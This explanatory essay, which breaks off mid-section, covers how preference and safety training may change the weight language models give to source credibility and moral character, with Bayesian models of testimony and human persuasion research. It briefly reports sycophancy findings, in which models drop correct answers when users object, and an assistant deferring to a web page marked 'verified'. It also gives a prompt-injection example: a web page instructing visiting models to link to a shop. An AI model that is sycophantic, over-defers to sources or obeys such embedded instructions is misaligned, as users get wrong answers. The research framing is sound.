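# How Preference Training Changes the Way Language Models Weigh the Source of a Claim

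## What is a source cue, and what does preference training do to a model?

Large language models, which power assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Like people, they change their answers depending on who makes a claim. A source cue is any information in the text about who or what makes a claim, such as a job title, the name of a newspaper, or a remark that the speaker is usually wrong. Developers train a model in several rounds before releasing it, and those rounds can change how much a source cue affects its answers.

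Suppose four people each claim that the same drug interacts with grapefruit: a pharmacologist, a stranger, a pharmacologist convicted of assault, and a kind neighbour. We know nothing else about them.

| Speaker | Expertise | Honesty | Moral valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacologist | high | no reason for doubt | neutral or good |
| Stranger | probably low | no reason for doubt | neutral |
| Pharmacologist convicted of assault | high | little affected by the conviction | bad |
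| Kind neighbour | probably low | perhaps slightly better than average | good |

Expertise is how often the source's belief on the matter is correct. Honesty is how likely the source is to report what it believes. Credibility is how likely the source is to report the truth on the matter, which depends on both expertise and honesty. Moral valence is how good or bad the source appears as a person or institution, whether or not this is relevant to its accuracy.

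Someone who only wants to know whether the claim about grapefruit is true should change their belief a good deal if either pharmacologist makes it, and by nearly the same amount for both. They should change it less for the neighbour or the stranger, but still somewhat, since either may have read the warning on the packet. The neighbour's kindness and the pharmacologist's conviction have almost no bearing on whether the claim is true.

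Moral information can sometimes be evidence about credibility. If the pharmacologist had been convicted of faking clinical trial data, the conviction would lower both the pharmacologist's moral valence and the honesty a listener should expect on this kind of claim. It is reasonable for the listener to use the conviction this way, as long as it counts for no more than it reveals about accuracy.

Research on persuasion has not always separated these things. Carl Hovland's group at Yale, which began the experimental study of persuasion, described credibility as expertise plus trustworthiness. James McCroskey's later rating scales for news sources added "character", which covers kindness, sympathy, selflessness and virtue. Including character may help explain why an audience accepts a message, since this tradition treats credibility as something the audience perceives, but a source's character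 is a poor guide to whether it is right about drugs.

Source cues also give different grounds for judging a source's credibility. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of how models choose between conflicting sources, borrows a distinction between presumed and reputed credibility. Presumed credibility rests on general assumptions about a kind of source, such as a government office or a social media account, while reputed credibility rests on what third parties report. "Pharmacologist" is a cue of the first kind, and "a stranger who gets these things wrong" is a cue of the second. Other cues are subtler. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), models had to settle on one number after reading several conflicting estimates, and the researchers varied whether a source described a method and whether it disclosed a conflict of interest.

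### How an assistant is made

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns only to predict text. The resulting base model can continue a document on drug interactions, but it has not yet been trained to be helpful in a conversation. All later training is called post-training.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because the institute published the data and the intermediate versions, or checkpoints, for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The next stage used another 100 billion tokens, chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and a third stage taught the model to handle long documents. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

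The Olmo team deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into the second of those stages, so the Olmo 3 base model was already trained on some assistant-like text. Comparing it with the released model will therefore understate the effect of training on such text.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer collects example conversations that show the behaviour it wants and trains the model to reproduce the assistant's side of them, still by predicting text. No one compares two answers at this stage or rewards the better one.

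Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a judgement of which is better. In the older method, the developer first trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements as a score. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for moving the assistant too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In both methods, the training signal is a preference for one answer over another. The judge need not be a person. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), an account of the energy that went into Olmo 3, lists DPO data among the material that the team generated by machine.

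Preference datasets are usually smaller than supervised fine-tuning datasets. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which followed the Olmo 3 recipe up to the end of DPO, used 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150 thousand pairs for DPO. The two sets overlap in subject, since both draw on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. WildChat supplied about 302,000 of the examples and 30,000 of the pairs. A small set can still have a large effect, so these sizes don't show which stage does more to change how a model uses sources.

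Developers can add safety data at more than one of these stages, both as examples of good refusals in supervised fine-tuning and as preference pairs in which a safe answer beats a harmful one. The term "safety tuning" describes the purpose of this material, while the other terms here describe methods. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, shows what safety tuning aims for. For certain categories of request, the model should refuse or give a "safe completion", which means helping with the harmless part. If a user asks for steps to build a bomb, the model should decline to give instructions but may explain general engineering practice. It should refuse to tell someone how to get away with shoplifting, but it should answer a shopkeeper who asks what to look out for, even though much of the information is the same.

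Such training teaches a model to consider the apparent purpose of a request. OpenAI does not want this to turn into general moralising. For example, if a user asks for a tobacco company's business plan, it counts a reply that questions the ethics as a violation. None of these rules concerns how far to believe a disreputable source on a factual point, so if safety tuning changes that, the change is a side effect.

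The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which the literature calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes answers to mathematics or programming problems, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more probable. The reward depends on being right, and nobody's liking enters into it. (In practice the line blurs. The Olmo team's reinforcement learning for its reasoning model also covered general chat, which has no answer key, so some of the reward there must come from a judgement of quality.)

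Preference training is only one of the stages after pretraining, and the evidence doesn't support attributing every change in the finished assistant to it. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from successive stages for sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user more than the user's evidence warrants. One test measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user merely objected. In Tülu 3, another open model family, the rate was highest after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO lowered it. In OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the rate rose at every stage.

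Rewarding correctness can also change how a model uses sources. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment in which prompts included a hint from the user that might, for example, be right half the time, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. On 512 arithmetic questions, the share of the model's answers that matched wrong hints changed during training, even though agreement itself was never rewarded. This is unsurprising, because following hints that tend to be right increases the reward. A finding about "the released model" therefore can't be attributed to preference training unless someone has measured the checkpoints before and after that stage. Olmo 3's RL-Zero variants provide a further control because they go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no supervised fine-tuning or preference training in between.

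### What it means for a model to believe something

"Belief" here means the probability a model assigns to an answer, as read from its outputs. The measurements don't depend on whether the model has beliefs in a fuller sense.

Researchers measure the probability in two main ways. Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and measured the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D where its answer was due, which takes a single pass through the model. They also let the models continue writing. The letter written matched the most probable one in at least 98.5% of cases, except in two base models that sometimes wrote no letter. The method does not cover models that reason at length before answering.

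For those, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, asked the same question 200 to 500 times and counted the answers, first without a hint and then with a line crediting an answer to a professor, the user's friend or the user's dog. Counting is slow, and it is imprecise for probabilities near 0 or 1, because 500 identical answers out of 500 cannot distinguish a probability of 0.999 from one of 0.99999.

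Log-odds are better than plain probabilities for comparing how far different sources move a model. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 89% to 99% are both ten points, but the first cuts the chance of error from 50% to 40%, while the second cuts it from 11% to 1%. The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). It is 0 at 50%, ln 4 (about 1.39) at 80%, and about −1.39 at 20%.

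Suppose the pharmacologist's statement multiplies the odds of a grapefruit interaction by nine. This adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the listener's log-odds, whatever they believed before. A listener at 50% moves to 90%, one at 80% moves to about 97%, and one at 99% moves to about 99.9%. The same evidence therefore moves them by 40, 17 and less than one percentage point. By Bayes' rule, independent pieces of evidence add in log-odds.

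The log-odds scale also fits the models' behavior. Guo and colleagues found that a hint raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by roughly the same average amount whether the model had given that answer a 10% or a 90% chance beforehand, although individual questions varied a lot. Yao and colleagues used a similar measure, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of two particular options, which let them separate how strongly a model preferred its own answer from how much a claim reduced that preference.

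A prompt can also shift the log-odds toward an option without giving evidence for it. When Yao and colleagues added a sentence that only mentioned an option ("One of the listed options is B"), that option became more probable. Part of what looks like trust in a source can therefore be an effect of naming the answer in the prompt, so a careful experiment has to compare sources with each other or with a bare mention.

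### Authority to instruct and weight as evidence

"Authority" can refer to whose instructions an assistant follows, or to whose statements it treats as evidence and how much weight it gives them. The assistant has to handle these two kinds of authority differently.

Developers have written a good deal about the first. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions in a chain of command, from highest to lowest: the company's fixed rules, its system messages, instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, instructions from the user, and defaults that context can override. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, similarly names the "principals" on whose behalf its model acts: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its models, and the end users. OpenAI reorganised its document in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the chain of command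 fundamentally unchanged.

Quoted text, attached files and the output of tools such as web search are at the bottom of OpenAI's ranking and have no authority by default. The model must treat any instructions in them "as information rather than instructions to follow". Suppose an assistant looks up the drug and finds a page that describes the grapefruit interaction and also contains an instruction for visiting language models to link to a certain shop. The assistant should ignore the instruction, but it still has to decide how far to believe the claim about grapefruit. The ranking doesn't help with that, because a page from a medicines regulator and one from a juice company both lack authority to instruct the model, even though they have very different weight as evidence.

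A user's authority to give the assistant instructions does not make the user's factual claims more credible. If a user tells the assistant to write in French, it should do so. But if the same user asserts that grapefruit is harmless with every drug, the assistant should treat the user like any other source and weigh the claim by the expertise and honesty the conversation gives it reason to expect.

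Kumar and Chopra (2026) make the same distinction in *Authority Bias in Language Models*. They note that training on an instruction hierarchy addresses which instructions a model should follow when messages conflict, whereas they ask how attribution changes a model's acceptance of a fixed claim. In their example, an assistant correctly states a museum's closing time, then runs a web search and drops the right answer because a different time on a page is marked "verified". The assistant's error is giving a source too much weight, not disobeying anyone or following a malicious instruction. Kumar and Chopra also separate deference to an outside source from agreement with the user, and argue that each needs its own test because a model trained not to flatter users may still defer to a confidently worded web page.

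### The hypothesis

The central hypothesis is that safety and preference training makes models give too little weight to a source's credibility and too much to its moral standing. If this is right, an assistant's judgment of the grapefruit claim should depend less than its base model's on whether the source is the pharmacologist or the stranger, and more on whether the pharmacologist has a conviction. The first effect should be smaller than the difference in the sources' accuracy justifies, and the second should be larger.

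Testing this requires measurements before and after the training, and a standard for how much each source should change an answer. The standard is needed to tell whether a change is an improvement. A base model that barely distinguishes a professor from a passer-by gives too little weight to the source, and training that greatly increases that weight may bring it closer to the right amount or overshoot it.

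## When should the source of a claim change what one believes?

Bayes' theorem gives a standard for how much a report should change a listener's belief. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) applies it to everyday arguments. The listener needs to know how probable the claim seemed before the report, and how probable the report would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

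Write *C* for the claim and *R* for the event that the source reports it. The theorem gives

P(*C* | *R*) = P(*R* | *C*) × P(*C*) / P(*R*)

The probability that the claim is false has the same form, with "not *C*" in place of *C*. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(*R*) and leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × P(*R* | *C*) / P(*R* | not *C*)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Its natural logarithm is the amount the report should add to the listener's log-odds. A ratio of 1 should leave the listener's belief unchanged, and a ratio below 1 should lower it, which is why Hahn and colleagues think a known liar's word makes the opposite more likely.

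The likelihood ratio depends on how likely a source is to make a claim if it is false as well as if it is true, so a source can assert every true claim of some kind and still be useless. A neighbour who warns that every drug interacts with grapefruit will never miss a real interaction. But the neighbour would give the same warning about a drug that doesn't interact, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

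### A question with four options

Many tests of language models use multiple-choice questions with four options, and Guo and colleagues worked out the standard for that case. Suppose a source names the correct option with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If option B is correct, the source names B with probability *r*. If some other option is correct, the source errs with probability 1 − *r*, and a third of those errors land on B. The likelihood ratio for "the answer is B" is therefore *r* divided by (1 − *r*)/3, and the shift in log-odds is

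ln(3*r* / (1 − *r*))

| Source's accuracy *r* | Likelihood ratio | Shift in log-odds | Belief that was 5% becomes | Belief that was 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 57 | +4.04 | 75% | 99% |
| 0.7 | 7 | +1.95 | 27% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 3 | +1.10 | 14% | 82% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 5% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 1/3 | −1.10 | 2% | 33% |

When a question has four options, a source that is right half the time is worth listening to, because guessing would be right only a quarter of the time. On a yes/no question, a source with the same accuracy would be no better than guessing. A source that is right only 10% of the time on four-option questions does worse than guessing, so if it picks option B, that is a reason to doubt B.

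The column for a 5% belief matters for judging stubbornness. A listener who gives B a 5% chance and then hears a source with 70% accuracy choose it should raise that chance to 27%, and should still think B is probably wrong. So keeping an answer after a good source disagrees does not show that the listener ignored the source.

The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. If one wrong option is a popular misconception, and a source that is right 70% of the time makes all its errors by choosing it, that choice has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, instead of 7.

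### Expertise and honesty

A single accuracy figure doesn't show why a source goes wrong. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) describes a carpenter who knows a great deal about wood but has a surplus to sell. Her expertise doesn't extend to neurosurgery, and her wish to sell may lead her to recommend the wrong kind of wood. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) includes both expertise and trustworthiness in a Bayesian network (a diagram of which quantities influence which), as a standard for arguments that rest on an expert's word.

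A simple version for yes/no claims needs two numbers. Let *e* be the source's expertise and *h* its honesty, both expressed as probabilities. Assume that a dishonest source reports the opposite of its belief, and that the source errs equally often in both directions. There are then two ways to get a true report: the source is right and honest, or it is wrong and lies, and so tells the truth by accident. The probability of a true report is

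*eh* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *h*)

With expertise 0.9 and honesty 0.9, the probability of a true report is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The likelihood ratio is 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6. If honesty falls to 0.6, the probability falls to 0.58 and the ratio to 0.58/0.42, or about 1.4. A listener who started at 50% should move to 82% in the first case and 58% in the second.

Expertise and honesty play the same role in this formula. A report from a neighbour with expertise 0.6 and honesty 0.9 is exactly as informative as one from an expert with expertise 0.9 and honesty 0.6. If either number is 0.5, the report provides no evidence, whatever the other number is.

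Laplace listed the same four combinations two centuries ago in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*: a witness may or may not deceive, and may or may not be mistaken. *On the Probability of Testimonies*, in the 1820 edition of his treatise on probability, poses the problem of a witness who announces which of *n* numbered tickets came out of an urn, given the witness's truthfulness and chance of error. The four-option question is similar to that problem with *n* equal to four.

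How much someone's word should count as evidence depends on what they do when they aren't being honest, as well as on how often they are honest. Some liars say whatever suits them, which may happen to be true, while others always say the opposite of what they believe. If a perfect expert is honest 60% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, the expert affirms a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2, for a likelihood ratio of 4. If the expert instead reverses the truth the other 40% of the time, those probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4, and the ratio falls to 1.5.

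### How a report changes trust in its source

Listeners usually have to judge the source and the claim together. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares the two best-known models of how to do this, one by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann and the other by the philosopher Erik Olsson.

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser whose reports have no connection with the truth, and the listener doesn't know which. Suppose the listener gives a 60% chance that the source is reliable and a 30% chance that the claim is true, and a randomiser would affirm the claim half the time. When the source affirms the claim, belief in it rises from 30% to 63%. Trust in the source falls from 60% to 47%, because a randomiser is more likely than a reliable source to affirm a claim this improbable. If the listener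 had given the claim a 90% chance beforehand, trust would have risen to 73%.

Olsson's model replaces the two types of source with a range of possible accuracies, from always right to always wrong. The listener spreads probability over that range and revises it after each report. This allows for a source worse than chance, which the basic Bovens and Hartmann model leaves out.

Both models imply that an implausible message should lower trust in whoever delivers it. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people respond this way. Participants rated a source's reliability from 0 to 10, then rated it again after learning what the source had said. One source, "Michael", recommended either valium or plenty of fluids for a severe cough. Among 131 participants, expected claims raised the ratings by 0.45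 points on average and unexpected claims lowered them by 1.12. In a repeat with 79 participants, expected claims raised the ratings by 0.51, but unexpected claims lowered them by only 0.2, a change too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero.

It is reasonable to lose some trust in a source who says something implausible, but a listener whose starting belief is wrong will then lose trust in the people who could correct it.

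### Copied reports, shared faults and motives

When several sources agree, the listener can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the reports are independent given whether the claim is true. If three pharmacologists each have a ratio of 4.6 and examined the question separately, their combined ratio is about 94. If two of them only repeated what the third told them, the combined ratio is still 4.6, because they would have repeated it whether or not it was true.

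In intermediate cases, the sources don't copy each other but share a weakness. Madsen and colleagues describe doctors who trained on the same low-standard course, and an intelligence agency that hears about weapons of mass destruction from several sources with the same flawed approach. Bovens and Hartmann's model shows how much a shared weakness can reduce the value of agreement as evidence. Suppose two sources each have a 60% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source affirms the claim half the time, whether or not it is true. If both affirm the claim, the likelihood ratio is 16 if their reliabilities are independent, 7 if they must be reliable or unreliable together, and 4 if one copied the other.

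Independent agreement also restores trust in a source. In the earlier example, trust in the source fell from 60% to 47% because it made an unlikely claim. If a second independent source made the same claim, trust in the first would rise to about 65%.

However, independent sources are not always more convincing than connected ones, which Collins and colleagues note as one of the surprising results of Bovens and Hartmann's work. Suppose each source has only a 10% chance of being reliable, and a randomiser would affirm this claim only 20% of the time. Two sources with independent reliabilities then give a combined ratio of 2.4, while two that are reliable or unreliable together give 3.8. Two randomisers would rarely both affirm the claim, so agreement between connected sources is good evidence that their shared training or method works. With independent reliabilities, it is more likely that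 only one source is reliable.

Motives also make a source's honesty depend on what it is saying. Suppose the carpenter calls her surplus wood suitable in 95% of the cases where it is suitable and 80% of those where it isn't. Her recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, so it is almost worthless as evidence. She calls the wood unsuitable in 20% of the cases where it is unsuitable and only 5% of those where it is suitable. That statement has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the wood being unsuitable, so it is much stronger evidence.

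Statements against interest carry extra weight because people usually don't make them unless they believe them. US federal courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but they admit some that were damaging to the person who made them, if that person is unavailable to testify. But a seller who knows that admissions are persuasive may admit a small defect so that buyers believe him when he denies a large one, and a listener who suspects this should give the admission less weight.

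### When moral character is evidence

A moral fact about a source, such as a vice, should change the listener's belief in a claim only if it changes the likelihood ratio of the report. In the simple model, it can do this only by changing the values for the source's expertise or honesty.

By this test, faking trial data is a reason to trust the pharmacologist less about grapefruit, but the assault conviction is not. Habitual carelessness may also be a reason, because it bears on expertise. A careless researcher's sincere beliefs will be wrong more often.

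Vices may tend to go together, so that a violent person is also a little more likely to lie, but under the formula a small difference in honesty justifies only a small change in belief. If the assault conviction lowers our estimate of the pharmacologist's honesty from 0.90 to 0.88, the likelihood ratio falls from 4.6 to 4.1, and the shift in log-odds from 1.52 to 1.41. If a fraud conviction lowers the estimate to 0.6, the shift falls to 0.32. A listener who treats the two convictions alike is making a large mistake about at least one of them.

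Better information about accuracy can also make character irrelevant. If we have checked several hundred of the pharmacologist's statements about drug interactions and found 90% of them correct, that figure already reflects any dishonesty. Lowering our estimate because of the conviction would count the dishonesty twice, unless the conviction suggests that future statements will differ from past ones.

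Virtue works the same way and can even make a source less credible. A kind neighbour may be more likely than an unkind one to say that a worrying symptom is nothing serious. If the neighbour would say this whether or not it was true, the kindness makes the report weaker evidence.

People can easily confuse an institution's moral standing with its motives. A tobacco company has a motive to say that its products are safe, so that claim deserves little weight. But the company may know more than anyone about how it makes its cigarettes, and an admission that they cause a particular disease would be strong evidence. A listener who discounts everything the company says because it does harm will wrongly discount the admission too.

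### Is it a fallacy to judge a claim by its source?

Traditional textbooks on critical thinking tell students to judge the argument, not the person. Collins and colleagues describe how this tradition treated both ad hominem arguments, which attack the person making a claim, and appeals to authority as fallacies, though more recent writers accept that some of them are reasonable. Such an argument is reasonable when the fact it cites about the source changes the likelihood ratio. A man's financial interest in a drug can therefore be a good reason to give his word about it less weight, while his conviction for assault usually isn't.

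If a source turns out to be worthless, the likelihood ratio becomes 1 and the listener should return to the belief they held before the report, not conclude that the claim is false. They should believe the claim less than they did before the report only if they have reason to think the source is wrong more often than chance. Participants in the experiments by Collins and colleagues came to believe a claim less after hearing it from an unreliable source, such as a drug addict giving medical advice, though lack of expertise alone would not justify this.

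The genetic fallacy is the related mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim because of its origin when the origin no longer matters. Origin matters to the extent that we lack better evidence. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Before the structure was tested, a chemist could reasonably have objected that a daydream is a poor reason to believe anything about benzene. That objection became irrelevant once chemists had tested the structure.

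The same reasoning explains when it stops mattering who makes an argument. An expert's opinion is useful because it suggests that good evidence exists, even if we haven't seen it. If we can see and assess all of that evidence, the expert's endorsement adds little. A mathematical proof that a listener can check line by line is just as good from a convicted criminal as from a professor.

Most arguments outside mathematics have premises that the listener must take on trust. In one of the dialogues Hahn and colleagues wrote, a man named Dave says a drug is safe because fifty experiments found no side effects. Anyone can follow the reasoning, but its strength depends on whether the experiments took place, so it matters whether Dave read about them in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. Merdes and colleagues distinguish a doctor who says that a patient has a disease from a doctor who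 passes on a blood test result. In the second case, the patient can consider separately what the result implies and whether the doctor reported it correctly.

An unreliable source also limits how convincing any evidence can be. Hahn and colleagues illustrate this with a source that has a 60% chance of being reliable and reports increasingly strong evidence, up to a likelihood ratio of about ten trillion. Such evidence would make the listener almost certain if the source were perfectly reliable, but here belief levels off well short of certainty because stronger evidence does nothing to rule out the possibility that the source got it wrong or made it up.

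A source's motives remain relevant even when every premise is true. A lawyer may present ten accurate facts and leave out an eleventh that would undermine the case. The listener can verify all ten without learning what is missing, but a source's interests and competence are evidence about what it may have left out.

People who judge a claim by its source can also trust the source too little. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), calls it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. Her main example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whose truthful testimony an all-white jury refuses to believe. The jury greatly underestimates his honesty, so it gives his report a likelihood ratio much closer to 1 than it should. Fricker's point is partly moral, since the jury wrongs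 him as someone who knows things and can tell them to others, but the jury also gets the facts wrong and reaches the wrong verdict.

If we know only a speaker's occupation, the average accuracy of people in that occupation is legitimate evidence. The formula would treat an accurate statistic about any other group the same way, but some philosophers argue that using certain statistics wrongs the individual even when they are accurate. That dispute doesn't affect the case Fricker emphasises, in which a low estimate of the speaker's accuracy comes from prejudice and persists despite good evidence against it. Evidence about the individual, such as a record of accurate statements, should largely replace the group average.

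### What if nobody knows how reliable the source is?

The calculations above took *r*, *e* and *h* as given, but real sources don't come with these numbers, which is the most serious practical objection to the Bayesian account. Merdes and colleagues distinguish two ways of estimating reliability. The better one compares a source's past reports with what turned out to be true, as manufacturers do with pregnancy tests. Without such a record, a listener can only check whether the source's reports fit what the listener already believes. Bovens and Hartmann's model and Olsson's model both use this second method.

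Merdes and colleagues tested this second method in simulations. A simulated listener received ten true-or-false reports about a claim from one source and revised its trust in the source after each. The researchers then compared its final degree of belief in the claim with the truth. When the listeners started at 50% on the claim, both models were about as accurate as a listener whose trust stayed at the same moderate starting level. Neither model could detect a consistent liar, because each started with some trust and so treated the liar's consistent reports as confirmation. Olsson's model did better when it was given in advance how often claims of this kind were true, but it still made large errors with many unreliable sources.

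In the simulations, the listeners' final beliefs also depended on the order in which the reports arrived, because the listeners updated after each report and used the revised trust to judge the next one. This dependence on order is hard to defend as rational. Considering all the reports together avoids the problem, but Merdes and colleagues argue that the result then depends too heavily on the listener's initial trust. They conclude that neither model shows how to estimate reliability accurately from the reports alone.

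*The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, by Henderson and Gebharter, shows that two Bayesian listeners can move in opposite directions on the same evidence because they started with different views of the sources. This can happen even if their opinions about the claim itself do not affect how they process the evidence. Bayesian updating does not guarantee agreement or accuracy if the initial estimates of reliability are poor.

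Some philosophers doubt that the estimates should be high even for experts. Mizrahi argues that appeals to expert opinion are weak because an expert's judging something to be true doesn't make it much more probable. This is a claim about the size of the likelihood ratio. If experts in some field do little better than chance, the formula already implies that their reports should change our beliefs little. Whether they do has to be judged from each field's record, and nothing in the argument supports discounting experts in a field with a good one.

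A listener can often weigh a claim without knowing exactly how accurate its source is. For a single report on a yes/no claim, from a source that errs equally often whether the claim is true or false, only the average of the possible accuracies matters. If a source is equally likely to be 90% accurate or guessing, the listener should treat it as 70% accurate and use a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. In Olsson's model, too, the change in belief depends only on this average. The spread of possible accuracies matters when the same source makes several reports, because a mistake about its reliability then affects all of them.

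A listener who ignores the source of a claim and gives every speaker the same weight is assuming that all speakers are equally reliable. That assumption is usually less accurate than a rough estimate based on each speaker's training, motives and record.

Many judgements only require ranking sources, and we can rank a pharmacologist above a stranger on drug interactions without knowing exactly how accurate either is. To check whether a model shifts its belief by the right amount, an experimenter can state a source's accuracy in the prompt and compare the model's shift with the one the formula gives.

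## How well do people use expertise and reliability when deciding what to believe?

People usually change their minds more for sources they consider expert and honest, as they should. It is harder to establish whether they change them by the right amount, because most persuasion experiments don't specify how accurate the source is.

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students a booklet of four articles, on antihistamines, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. They wrote two versions of each article, arguing opposite sides, and put the name of a trusted or a distrusted source at the end. Some students read an article on submarines attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, while others read the same article attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In a questionnaire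 five days earlier, 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

Sixty-one students attended every session, giving 244 readings of an article. The researchers counted how many opinions moved toward the article's conclusion and subtracted those that moved away. The net change was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. The students learned the facts about equally well from both, answering 84% and 82% of the quiz questions correctly, so the source affected their opinions much more than their learning.

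The effect varied a lot by topic. Oppenheimer produced a net change of 36% and *Pravda* none, but on cinemas a film-gossip columnist produced slightly more change than *Fortune* magazine (16.7% against 12.9%). With about 30 readers for each, that difference could easily be chance, though such a columnist may also know something about cinemas. A bigger limitation is that Oppenheimer and *Pravda* differed in expertise, expected honesty, motive and, for American students in 1951, moral standing. We can't tell from the experiment which of these the students were using.

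The source's name also affected how students judged the reasoning. Among students who didn't already agree with an article, 50% thought the facts it presented justified its conclusion when the source was trusted, and 37% when the source was distrusted. The facts presented were identical in both cases, and the question was about those facts, not about anything a distrusted author may well have left out.

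A later review of five decades of experiments, *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004), found that highly credible sources were generally more persuasive, although under some conditions high credibility was a liability. The size of the advantage also depends on what credible sources are compared with. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled experiments that measured opinions at least twice, and found that messages from credible sources were no more persuasive than messages with no information about the source. Kumkale and Albarracín suggest that participants assumed a source was credible when they were told nothing about it. If so, much of the credibility effect comes from people discounting sources with low credibility.

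### The sleeper effect

Hovland and Weiss tested their students again after four weeks. The net change had fallen by 10.7 points for trusted sources and risen by 7.4 for distrusted ones, leaving them almost level at 12.3% and 14.0%. A sleeper effect is a delayed rise in the influence of a message that came with a reason to doubt it. Hovland and two colleagues had introduced the term after studying a Second World War US Army film that had a larger effect on some of the soldiers' opinions after nine weeks than after five days.

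Hovland and Weiss proposed that the connection between a message and its source weakens over time. A student asked about submarines remembers the arguments without thinking of *Pravda*, even though the student could name *Pravda* if asked for the source. They proposed this because more than half of the students in every group in the Yale experiment could still name the source after four weeks, which did not fit the original explanation that people forget the source sooner than the message.

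Other psychologists doubted that the effect existed. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, ran seven replications with 656 participants in total. In some, a "nature therapist" who opposed modern medicine argued against penicillin or routine check-ups. Agreement with the message didn't rise over the next two weeks, although the experiments had a 95% chance of detecting a rise of half a point on a 15-point scale. The credible source's influence did decline among participants who had no counterarguments ready. Gillig and Greenwald pointed out that studies after the original Army research had found a narrowing gap between sources, but never a statistically significant rise for a low-credibility source.

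Greenwald later helped find conditions under which agreement does rise over time. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues ran 17 experiments for *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (1988) and concluded that agreement rises only if people attend to the arguments, learn the reason for doubt after reading them, and then immediately rate the source's trustworthiness. In their last experiment, which measured opinions again after six weeks, agreement rose by 0.30 standard deviations when the reason for doubt followed the full message, and fell by a negligible 0.08 when it came first. They think the message and the reason for doubt push opinion in opposite directions, and that the effect of the reason for doubt fades faster.

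*The continued influence effect and situation models* offers another reason order should matter. A reader who knows the source from the start can consider its credibility while forming a picture of what happened. If the reader learns the source later, it becomes a separate memory that may lose its link to that picture.

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 sets of data. Over time, agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations among people who had received a message from a credible source. It rose by 0.08 among those who had received a message with a reason to doubt it, but it rose just as much among people who had received no message. On average, there was therefore no sleeper effect in the strict sense, only a narrowing gap between credible and doubtful sources. A strict sleeper effect was more likely when the message and the reason for doubt both had a strong initial effect, when the reason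 for doubt came last, and when people were able and motivated to think about the message. Most of the original studies were too small to settle the question on their own, with a median of 27 people in the groups that received a reason for doubt.

The argument over a strict sleeper effect matters less for the use of sources than it may seem. If the gap narrows for either reason, the source affects people's later opinions less than their first ones. *Pravda* is no more reliable on submarines after four weeks, so someone who still relies on its article should still discount it.

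The same problem affects warnings on false news. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, explain that a reader may see a story again without its "disputed" label, for example when a friend shares it, and not connect it with the earlier warning. In their study, belief in false headlines rose again within two weeks, even when participants had seen the warning before the headline.

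### A scientist and a guru

In *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022) studied how people respond to claims they have no way to judge. Their 10,195 participants in 24 countries each read two impressive-sounding but meaningless statements, one attributed at random to a scientist and the other to a spiritual guru.

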